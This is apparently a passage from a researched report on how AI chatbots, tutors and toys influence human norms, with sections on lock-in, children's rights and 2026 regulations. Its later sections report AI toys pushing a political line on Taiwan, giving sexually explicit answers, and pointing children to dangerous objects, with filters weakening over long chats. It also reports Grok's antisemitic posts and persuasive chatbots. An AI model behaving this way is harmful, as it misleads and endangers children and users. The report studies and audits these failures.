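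This result does better on the four tests than almost anything else in the research on AI and norms. The strategy outlasted the machines (independence), passed from one set of people to the next (a kind of persistence, though the median participant spent under 14 minutes on the study) and worked on networks the players hadn't seen (extension). Nobody tested enforcement, and there would have been little to find, because the strategy is a skill and a player who avoids losses lowers only her own score.

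The strategy survived when it was hard for people to discover, easy for them to learn, and visibly better than the alternative. In pilot studies, people found simpler strategies without help, and couldn't pass on strategies that needed a long, exact sequence of moves. In an earlier experiment by the same group, described by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people copied a better strategy from an AI, but later learners didn't take it up. In simulations, too, good strategies died out when learners couldn't easily tell who was doing well.

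Moral norms rarely meet the condition of being visibly better. In the game, 87% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer, but somebody deciding how frank to be with a grieving friend has no scores to consult. She may copy whoever people admire, or do what seems usual. People also punish those who break norms, which gives norms a source of stability that the game lacked. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a machine's norm would last longer or die out sooner than a machine's strategy.

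Six of the 15 mixed populations lost even this useful strategy over three handovers from people to people, an average loss of about 16% per handover. At that rate, fewer than one in five populations would still have it after ten handovers. Groups of eight are very small, though, and larger ones are less likely to lose an idea by chance.

### Convergence in speech and writing

Outside the laboratory, the clearest sign that people pick up habits from AI is their choice of words. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more than people do. Writers can paste in such words without adopting them, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words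 that had followed the same trend before its release.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The effect depended on the subject. In a sample covering all topics, "delve" rose by only about 9%, and in sports podcasts it fell slightly.

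Use of "delve" then fell, and by the end of the data it was 15% less common than expected in science and technology podcasts and 35% less common in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues note that the fall began when OpenAI made a newer model free and the public was learning to recognise the word as a sign of AI. Less exposure to the word could explain a return to the expected level, but not a drop below it. The drop suggests that speakers were avoiding the word, perhaps because they expected listeners to think less of them for using it. If so, AI had caused a norm against "delve" without teaching it to anyone, whereas the word's earlier rise was only a change of habit. Other words typical of AI, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common, possibly because fewer people noticed them.

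The same researchers ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether a chatbot can influence which words people say. In a picture-guessing game, the chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. People pick up words from each other in the same way, so this is evidence that chatbots influence speech through an ordinary process rather than a new one.

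AI suggestions can change what people describe, which matters more than changing their wording. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and composed an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others used a GPT-4o assistant that suggested how to continue. The Indians who used the assistant wrote more like the Americans, mentioned more Western things, and described Indian food and festivals as an outsider might. The assistant also saved the Americans more effort than it saved the Indians.

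The suggestions were on the screen throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the Indian writers' own tastes or habits changed. Even if they didn't, the emails might still influence readers. A young Indian who reads hundreds of such emails may conclude that this is how people now write to a boss, and start writing hers the same way.

### A simple model of convergence

Small shifts like these can add up. Suppose people's views on some question, such as how quickly one should answer an invitation, lie along a line. One AI holds a fixed position A, and in each round everybody moves a share α of the way from her current view x towards it:

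new x = x + α(A − x)

Everyone's distance from A shrinks by the same proportion, and so does the distance between any two people. After *t* rounds,

spread = (1 − α)ᵗ × original spread

If people move 10% of the way toward the same point each time, ten rounds leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original spread. Half of it is gone by the seventh round. People may not notice, because whoever was strictest at the start is still strictest at the end, and the group can keep having the same arguments over smaller differences.

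These assumptions are extreme, and relaxing them changes the result considerably. In the table, spread is the standard deviation and A is the average view at the start.

| Assumption | Spread after ten rounds | Eventual spread |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, and everyone moves 10% towards it | 35% | None |
| Two AIs, each half a standard deviation from the average, with users split at random | 48% | 50%, in two camps |
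| One AI that meets each user halfway between her view and A | 60% | None |
| One AI, while friends and family pull each person 10% of the way back to her original view | 55% | 50% |
| One AI, but one person in ten moves 10% away from it each time | 88% | Grows without limit |

Having several AIs helps only if they differ. If the two AIs were each 0.1 standard deviations from the average instead of 0.5, the spread after ten rounds would be about 35%, almost the same as with one AI.

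Partial personalisation slows convergence but does not stop it. An AI that agreed with every user would preserve the full range of views, but only because nobody would learn anything from it. It might also make people more certain of their views, but the model does not include this effect.

The pull of friends and family has a lasting effect and is probably realistic. The moral shifts that Lyu and colleagues produced with their chatbots had partly faded two weeks later. The last row is the most surprising. The tenth of people who react against the AI nearly cancel the fall in the overall spread of opinion, even though the other nine-tenths have converged. An opinion survey that reported only the overall spread would not show that convergence.

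Nobody has measured α for an ordinary chatbot, and it surely varies with the subject. The model also covers only people's own views, not what they do. In the office, opinions about leaving on time could converge completely while everyone still stayed until seven.

### When the AI also learns from its users

So far, the AI's position has been fixed. But real models learn from people's writing, which partly reflects what people have learned from models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can lead a whole population to settle on a false belief that later evidence can't easily dislodge.

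When chatbots and people learn norms from each other, the same evidence can be counted twice. Suppose a few pupils tell a chatbot that most people at their school cheat, and it starts describing cheating as common. Other pupils believe the chatbot and repeat the claim. The next version of the chatbot learns from what they say as if it were new evidence, and the first pupils take its answer as independent confirmation of what they said.

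In the mathematical version, one AI and its users, N in total, estimate some quantity from their own noisy observations and from each other. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group is certain to end up with a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, lock-in can occur when both weights are only slightly above 0.1, a condition Qiu and colleagues call relatively weak. But this depends on the AI adding up users' beliefs as though each were new evidence. If the AI instead gave all 100 users together the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues similarly concede that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group.

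The model applies only to questions with a true answer that people can get wrong. Many moral questions may not have one, but questions about what other people do or approve of always do. The hypothesis therefore fits descriptive and injunctive norms quite well. For example, a population could lock in the false belief that everybody cheats, and people might then cheat because they believe it, which would make the belief true.

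The evidence is much weaker than the theorem. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small LLM and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, the simulated people converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told them how far to trust the authority, gave them no new evidence, and used the same LLM for all of them, so the simulated people may have agreed more readily than real people would.

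Qiu and colleagues also analysed a year of real conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Each of the three times a new version replaced an old one, the trend turned downwards. When the researchers followed the most active individuals and controlled for other differences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

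They call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at some tasks and so attract more requests for them. People can also ask about fewer subjects without agreeing more about any of them.

Norms can also be hard to change when no one holds a false belief. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, gives the example of neighbouring countries that keep different railway track widths because their trains and stations were built for them. Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left in cars built for driving on the right, which made overtaking dangerous. Even drivers who understood the problem couldn't fix it alone, so the whole country had to switch sides together. A norm that spread through AI could be just as hard to abandon, even if everyone came to dislike it and the AI had long stopped recommending it.

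### Textbooks and television as a benchmark

Economists' studies of earlier media offer a benchmark for effects over years or decades. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines new politics textbooks that China introduced in high schools between 2004 and 2010. Provinces adopted them in different years, so students a year apart had used different books. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had used the new books had more favourable views of China's government and were more sceptical of free markets, as the authorities had intended. The evidence on behaviour was mixed.

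Soap operas may have changed behaviour without anybody planning it. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea studied the gradual spread of Globo, a Brazilian network whose soap opera heroines mostly had one child or none. Where Globo arrived, women became roughly 5% less likely to give birth in a given year, and parents began naming babies after the characters. This is a large effect for a television programme but a small part of Brazil's overall decline in births per woman, which fell by more than half between 1960 and 1991. The study can't distinguish women who wanted fewer children from women who now expected less disapproval for having fewer.

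Sesame Street offers the closest parallel for the claim that childhood use of AI shapes adults. *Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019) compared American counties with good and poor reception when the programme began in 1969. Young children in counties with good reception were later more likely to be in the right school year for their age. The evidence on their education and earnings as adults was inconclusive, even with census data from up to three decades later. The effect the study did find was on schooling, which is much easier to measure than a norm.

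These studies make it plausible that AI could modestly shift attitudes or behaviour across a whole country without arguing for anything, and that some of the change could last for years. They don't show how large the effect of AI will be. A chatbot can answer people's objections, which a soap opera can't, and this might make it more persuasive. But it may also give different people different answers, and its developer may replace it within months, while a textbook stays the same for years and students are tested on it.

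Earlier media were also more public. Brazilian women knew their neighbours were watching the same heroine, and could hear what they thought of her the next day. Viewers could therefore learn what others would accept, as well as change their own minds. Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so AI may be better at changing opinions than at showing people that others have changed theirs.

AI's effect on norms will be harder to measure. Globo and the Chinese textbooks reached different places at different times, so researchers could compare places that had them with places that didn't yet, but OpenAI released ChatGPT across much of the world at once. The effects of AI tutors are easier to measure in countries that introduce them in stages, as El Salvador is doing.

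## Who may decide which norms AI systems teach

However large AI's effect on norms turns out to be, somebody has to choose what an AI tutor says when a child asks it about right and wrong. Suppose Ruth is nine, and her family belongs to a church that, like the Jehovah's Witnesses, doesn't celebrate birthdays. She asks her school's AI tutor whether it would be wrong to go to her friend's birthday party. The tutor would side with her church if it said yes, and contradict her parents if it said birthdays are harmless. It could say that families see this differently and that she should ask her mother. That is probably the best short answer, but it still implies that decent people can disagree about the rule, which her church may deny.

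Every reply favours some norm, including a refusal to answer. A tutor that says "I can only help with schoolwork" may leave Ruth thinking that people don't discuss religion at school, or that she shouldn't have asked. But some replies leave her much better able to make up her own mind later.

### When teaching becomes indoctrination

Education, persuasion, manipulation and indoctrination can all produce the same belief, but they differ in whether the learner can later examine and reject it.

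The difference is easier to see if we imagine that Polish schools in the 1970s had used AI tutors. In spring 1940, the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners, many of them in the forest of Katyn. The Soviet government blamed the German army until 1990, and communist Poland censored any other account.

A tutor that educated its pupils would have told them who did the shooting, shown them the evidence and explained what the Soviet government claimed. Persuasion tries to win a pupil over with reasons she can weigh, though it may leave out opposing ones. Manipulation bypasses her judgement, as a toy would by telling Ruth it will cry if she goes to the party. Indoctrination leaves a pupil unable or unwilling to reconsider, for example by teaching her that only traitors doubt the official account.

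A pupil's response to new evidence can show whether they were persuaded or indoctrinated. The Soviet account of the Katyn massacre blamed the Germans, but diaries from the graves stop in spring 1940, more than a year before the German army arrived. A pupil who accepted the Soviet account because it sounded convincing can see that the diaries count against it, while an indoctrinated pupil calls them forgeries without looking at them. Researchers could measure indoctrination by giving pupils good evidence against something a tutor had taught them and recording how they respond.

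By this test, teaching a child a true belief is indoctrination if it leaves her unable to question it. The test also allows for small children, who have to accept many rules before they can examine any. It is hard to apply to a single tutor, though, because a pupil's ability to reconsider depends on everything else she hears. The same one-sided lesson may be persuasion in a town with several newspapers but part of indoctrination in a country where the school, the press and the tutor all agree.

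### Parents, states, developers and the child

Ruth's parents know her better than any school or company does, and they will still be responsible for her after the school replaces the tutor. Belonging to their church may be one of the best things in her life, and a small church will struggle to survive if every outside teacher treats its rules as errors. Leaving these decisions to parents also keeps a single adviser from passing the same errors to every child. Her parents can therefore fairly ask the tutor to describe their rule accurately and not urge Ruth to break it, but they can't fairly ask it to tell her that her friend is wicked or, falsely, that no Christian celebrates birthdays.

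In teaching history, parents are most useful as a check on the state. A Polish family whose grandfather never came back from the war might have known what happened in 1940 even though the school denied it. But parents don't have special knowledge of history just because they have children, and some would want a tutor to repeat their own falsehoods.

The state can argue that Ruth will share a country with people who celebrate birthdays, and that some parents would raise their children to despise their neighbours. A public curriculum can reach those children too, and in a democracy, voters can read it and change it. The European Court of Human Rights considered the limits of this authority in *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), when it ruled against three Danish couples who had objected to compulsory sex education in state schools. But the court also said that schools must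 convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner", and that a state may not aim at indoctrination that disregards parents' convictions. By that standard, a school's tutor may teach Ruth why other families celebrate birthdays, even against her parents' wishes, but may not try to talk her out of her religion.

The official account of Katyn fails the same standard. Even if voters chose a government and its view of history, that can't justify hiding what it and its predecessors did from the next generation of voters, who need this information to judge it. One-sided selection is harder to judge than falsehood, because every curriculum leaves out most of history. A course on a civil war could contain nothing false and still mention only one side's massacres. An AI tutor makes such a course more powerful than a textbook would, since the tutor can answer a sceptical pupil's objections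 one by one and record who raised them.

Nobody elected the developers, and they often profit when children keep talking to their products. The case for letting them decide is mainly practical, since they set a model's default behaviour whether they want to or not and can test it more thoroughly than most ministries can. If they publish their principles, parents in any country can check the product against them. Developers can also refuse to sell a government a tutor that lies. For Ruth, a policy of describing religious views fairly without endorsing any would work well. Even-handedness alone would fail for Katyn, because a tutor that presented the Soviet and Polish accounts as equally respectable opinions would mislead its pupils. Developers also need to commit to accuracy and keep that commitment when a large customer objects.

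Ruth has a claim too. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust. Ruth can't yet choose a religion, but adults can already violate her right to choose one later by making sure she never becomes able to. Feinberg discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The parents feared that high school would draw the children away from the Amish way of life. Feinberg thought the court had paid too little attention to the children, who might one day want a life that required more schooling.

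The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every future open. A child who spends a year on each of ten religions never finds out what it is like to grow up in one. This is a good objection to giving children as many options as possible, but not to a more modest right to learn enough to question their upbringing and, if necessary, leave it.

On this view, the tutor should explain the reason for Ruth's family rule and mention that most other Christians disagree with it. It needn't help a nine-year-old go to the party without her parents knowing. If she asks again at 16, the tutor should discuss the rule more fully. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, parents may similarly direct how a child exercises freedom of religion "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child".

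In the Katyn case, the child's claim should outweigh the state's, because a pupil who hears the same account everywhere may never find out that it is false. The Salvadoran girl who asks her tutor about the peace accords likewise has a claim to hear both the president's criticism of them and the arguments of people who defend them.

These claims can mostly coexist if each covers different decisions. Parents can guide a young child's religious practice, and an elected government can decide what every child has to study. Neither should be able to make an AI tutor lie or hide that other people disagree, and developers should refuse such requests.

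### The rules in December 2026

Among the main rules, only China's specify which political values providers' AI systems must respect. The European and Californian rules cover safety and certain methods of influence, and mostly do not regulate the content of lessons.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the ban applies only if a system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes both bans as meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions, which is close to the worry about indoctrination. But if an AI tutor taught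 pupils the Soviet account of Katyn, it would change their beliefs, and a court might struggle to identify any distorted behaviour or significant harm.

Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that, under the guidelines, a system breaks the ban only if it goes beyond "lawful persuasion". The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the guidelines are not binding, so courts may set a different limit. They might reasonably be stricter when the user is a nine-year-old, who is less able than an adult to weigh what a chatbot tells her.

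California has more detailed rules on how chatbots may treat children. Under *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (California Legislature, 2025), operators who know a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. In September 2026, the state passed a much stricter replacement for these provisions, called Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, but it exempts stand-alone voice assistants.

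The statute, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires operators to assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and illegal discrimination. The list doesn't include changing a child's religion or politics. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest or encouraging the child to hide that she uses it. By default, the chatbot can't draw on earlier conversations, and a child can use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

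Lawmakers wrote these provisions for safety, but the provisions also restrict affirmation and emotional attachment, through which a chatbot could pass on norms. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). California also temporarily banned the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026).

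China regulates the values of AI systems as well as their safety. Its 2023 rules for generative AI required providers to uphold "core socialist values". According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, measures for human-like services supplemented these rules from 15 July 2026. Article 8 of the measures bans content that violates socialist core values, promotes "historical nihilism" or conducts illegal religious activities. "Historical nihilism" is the Communist Party's name for accounts of the past that undermine its own, so the rule could require a tutor to give a partisan account of history. If Ruth lived in China and the state had banned her church, a tutor that helped her practise her religion might break the law.

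Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that a draft of the measures also required training data to be consistent with socialist core values and to reflect traditional Chinese culture. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that such a requirement shapes a model before anybody uses it. The final measures have a separate safety list for minors, which covers content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, extreme emotional reactions or harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

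UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, issued the third edition of its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. The guidance isn't legally binding. It focuses on children's rights, including safety, privacy and fair treatment, and doesn't prescribe a political or religious outlook. While UNICEF was preparing it, two of the agency's staff, Vosloo and Aptel (2025), addressed influence more directly in *Beyond algorithms*. They warned that persuasive chatbots could undermine children's right to freedom of thought, even through unintended bias. They called for limits on persuasive techniques aimed at young users, and for companies to withhold features from children when in doubt. Their evidence of persuasion came from adults, including an unauthorised experiment on Reddit, so their case for protecting children is precautionary.

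Developers' published principles for minors are also mainly about safety. In December 2025, OpenAI added a section on users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The section puts teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourages them to seek support offline, and tells models to treat them neither as small children nor as adults. Values are covered by the principles for all users, which tell models to be objective and not to steer people towards an agenda. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, although other companies can build Claude into products for children. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for even-handedness on contested political questions and respect for people's ability to reason for themselves. Outsiders can test models against these documents, but the documents aren't evidence that the models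 follow them.

### A toy with a view on Taiwan

At least one AI toy sold in the United States has voiced one side of a political dispute. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*, from December 2025, describes tests of Miiloo, a plush toy made by the Chinese company Miriat and advertised for children aged three and older. Miiloo was among the top inexpensive results for "AI toy for kids" on Amazon. When the testers asked whether Taiwan was a country, the toy repeatedly lowered its voice and insisted that "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", according to Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti*.

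This is good evidence about the toy's answers, but it doesn't establish where they came from. The toymaker may have written instructions about Taiwan, or it may have used a model that its developer had trained to comply with Chinese rules. In the second case, one country's content rules would have reached children in another without anybody deciding to export them. Few three-year-olds ask about Taiwan, and the test also can't show that the toy influenced anyone.

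NBC tested more toys in November 2026. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a plush cat called Pixie-Paw described atrocities in graphic detail, including a massacre of Polish prisoners by Soviet soldiers, presumably Katyn. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw the toy. The toy's account of the massacre may well have been accurate, but it was unsuitable for a three-year-old. A government that wanted to keep a massacre out of lessons for 15-year-olds could also claim to be protecting children. Schools should therefore have to say publicly what an AI tutor leaves out and at what age pupils will learn it.

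### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Lawmakers often require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but there is little reason to expect disclosure to reduce the chatbots' influence. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an approving chatbot influenced adults even when it was labeled as AI. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, in *Risks and Consequences of Children’s Use of Social AI*, cite a study of children aged six to ten in which 65% thought an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% thought they could trust it with a secret. The questions were about an AI assistant, so a notice saying "this is AI" would probably not have changed many answers.

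Publishing a tutor's hidden instructions would be more informative. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions about two months before the chatbot's antisemitic posts, and this helped outsiders connect the posts to new wording in the instructions. This was a single incident, not a test, and publication helped journalists more than users. A nine-year-old won't read a tutor's instructions, but a parent or teacher could.

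Warning adults in advance failed with slanted writing assistants but worked when people could check the AI's advice or had a reason to see it as an opponent. No published experiment appears to have tested whether warnings protect children's values. A vague warning that the tutor "may be biased" might just make Ruth doubt everything it says, including its accurate account of why other families celebrate birthdays.

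Researchers have tested tutors that ask questions before they answer, but on schoolwork rather than values. In the Turkish trial, the ordinary maths tutor harmed pupils' exam results, but the one that gave hints did not. A tutor could ask Ruth why her family has its rule, and how she thinks her friend would feel if she stayed away. This might help her reason, but a leading question such as "Do you think God would really mind a piece of cake?" would reveal the tutor's opinion. A trial would therefore have to check whether pupils could give good reasons for a view they rejected, as well as whether they had become more thoughtful in general.

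Radesky and colleagues also propose designs that help children think for themselves, and limits on how humanlike chatbots seem. Shah and Murphy-Reuter suggest that toys should send children to a trusted adult at certain moments. They describe a toy that ran out of battery and told a five-year-old to find a charger, so he began searching the house alone. The proposals are sensible, but neither article tests them. Sending a child to an adult can go wrong if that adult is the cause of the child's problem. Under Adam's Law, an operator responding to a crisis shouldn't notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child.

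Another option is to let families or schools choose a tutor's values. The technology may be only partly ready, since the models that Tao and colleagues tested didn't always follow an instruction to answer like people from a given country. Even if newer models do better, a hidden setting could mislead a child. If Ruth doesn't know that her parents set the tutor to agree with their church, she may take its answer as independent confirmation of what they told her. The setting should therefore be visible to her, and it should change the tutor's advice but not the facts it reports. No trial appears to have tested how such settings affect children.

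Audits have the best record of finding problems. In 2026, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested seven chatbot toys, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Common Sense Media (2026) tested three toys, found that their design encouraged emotional attachment, and advised against AI toys for children aged five and under. Such tests can also change what shops sell. After NBC's reports, Amazon began requiring brands that sell AI toys to get advance approval and meet extra safety and privacy standards, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026).

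An audit can easily miss a rare slant, though. If a slant appears in one conversation in 50, auditors need 149 independent test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a slant appears only after half an hour of conversation, as with the toys' weakening filters, auditors won't find it with short tests, however many they run.

Auditors could look for slant without deciding which values are right. They could ask a chatbot about Ruth's church and a larger one in the same words, or about massacres by each side in a war, and publish the differences in its answers. They would still need historians to judge whether a difference was bias or reflected what happened. Under Adam's Law, operators of existing chatbots must have their first child-safety audits by January 2029, but the law doesn't require auditors to test for political or religious slant.
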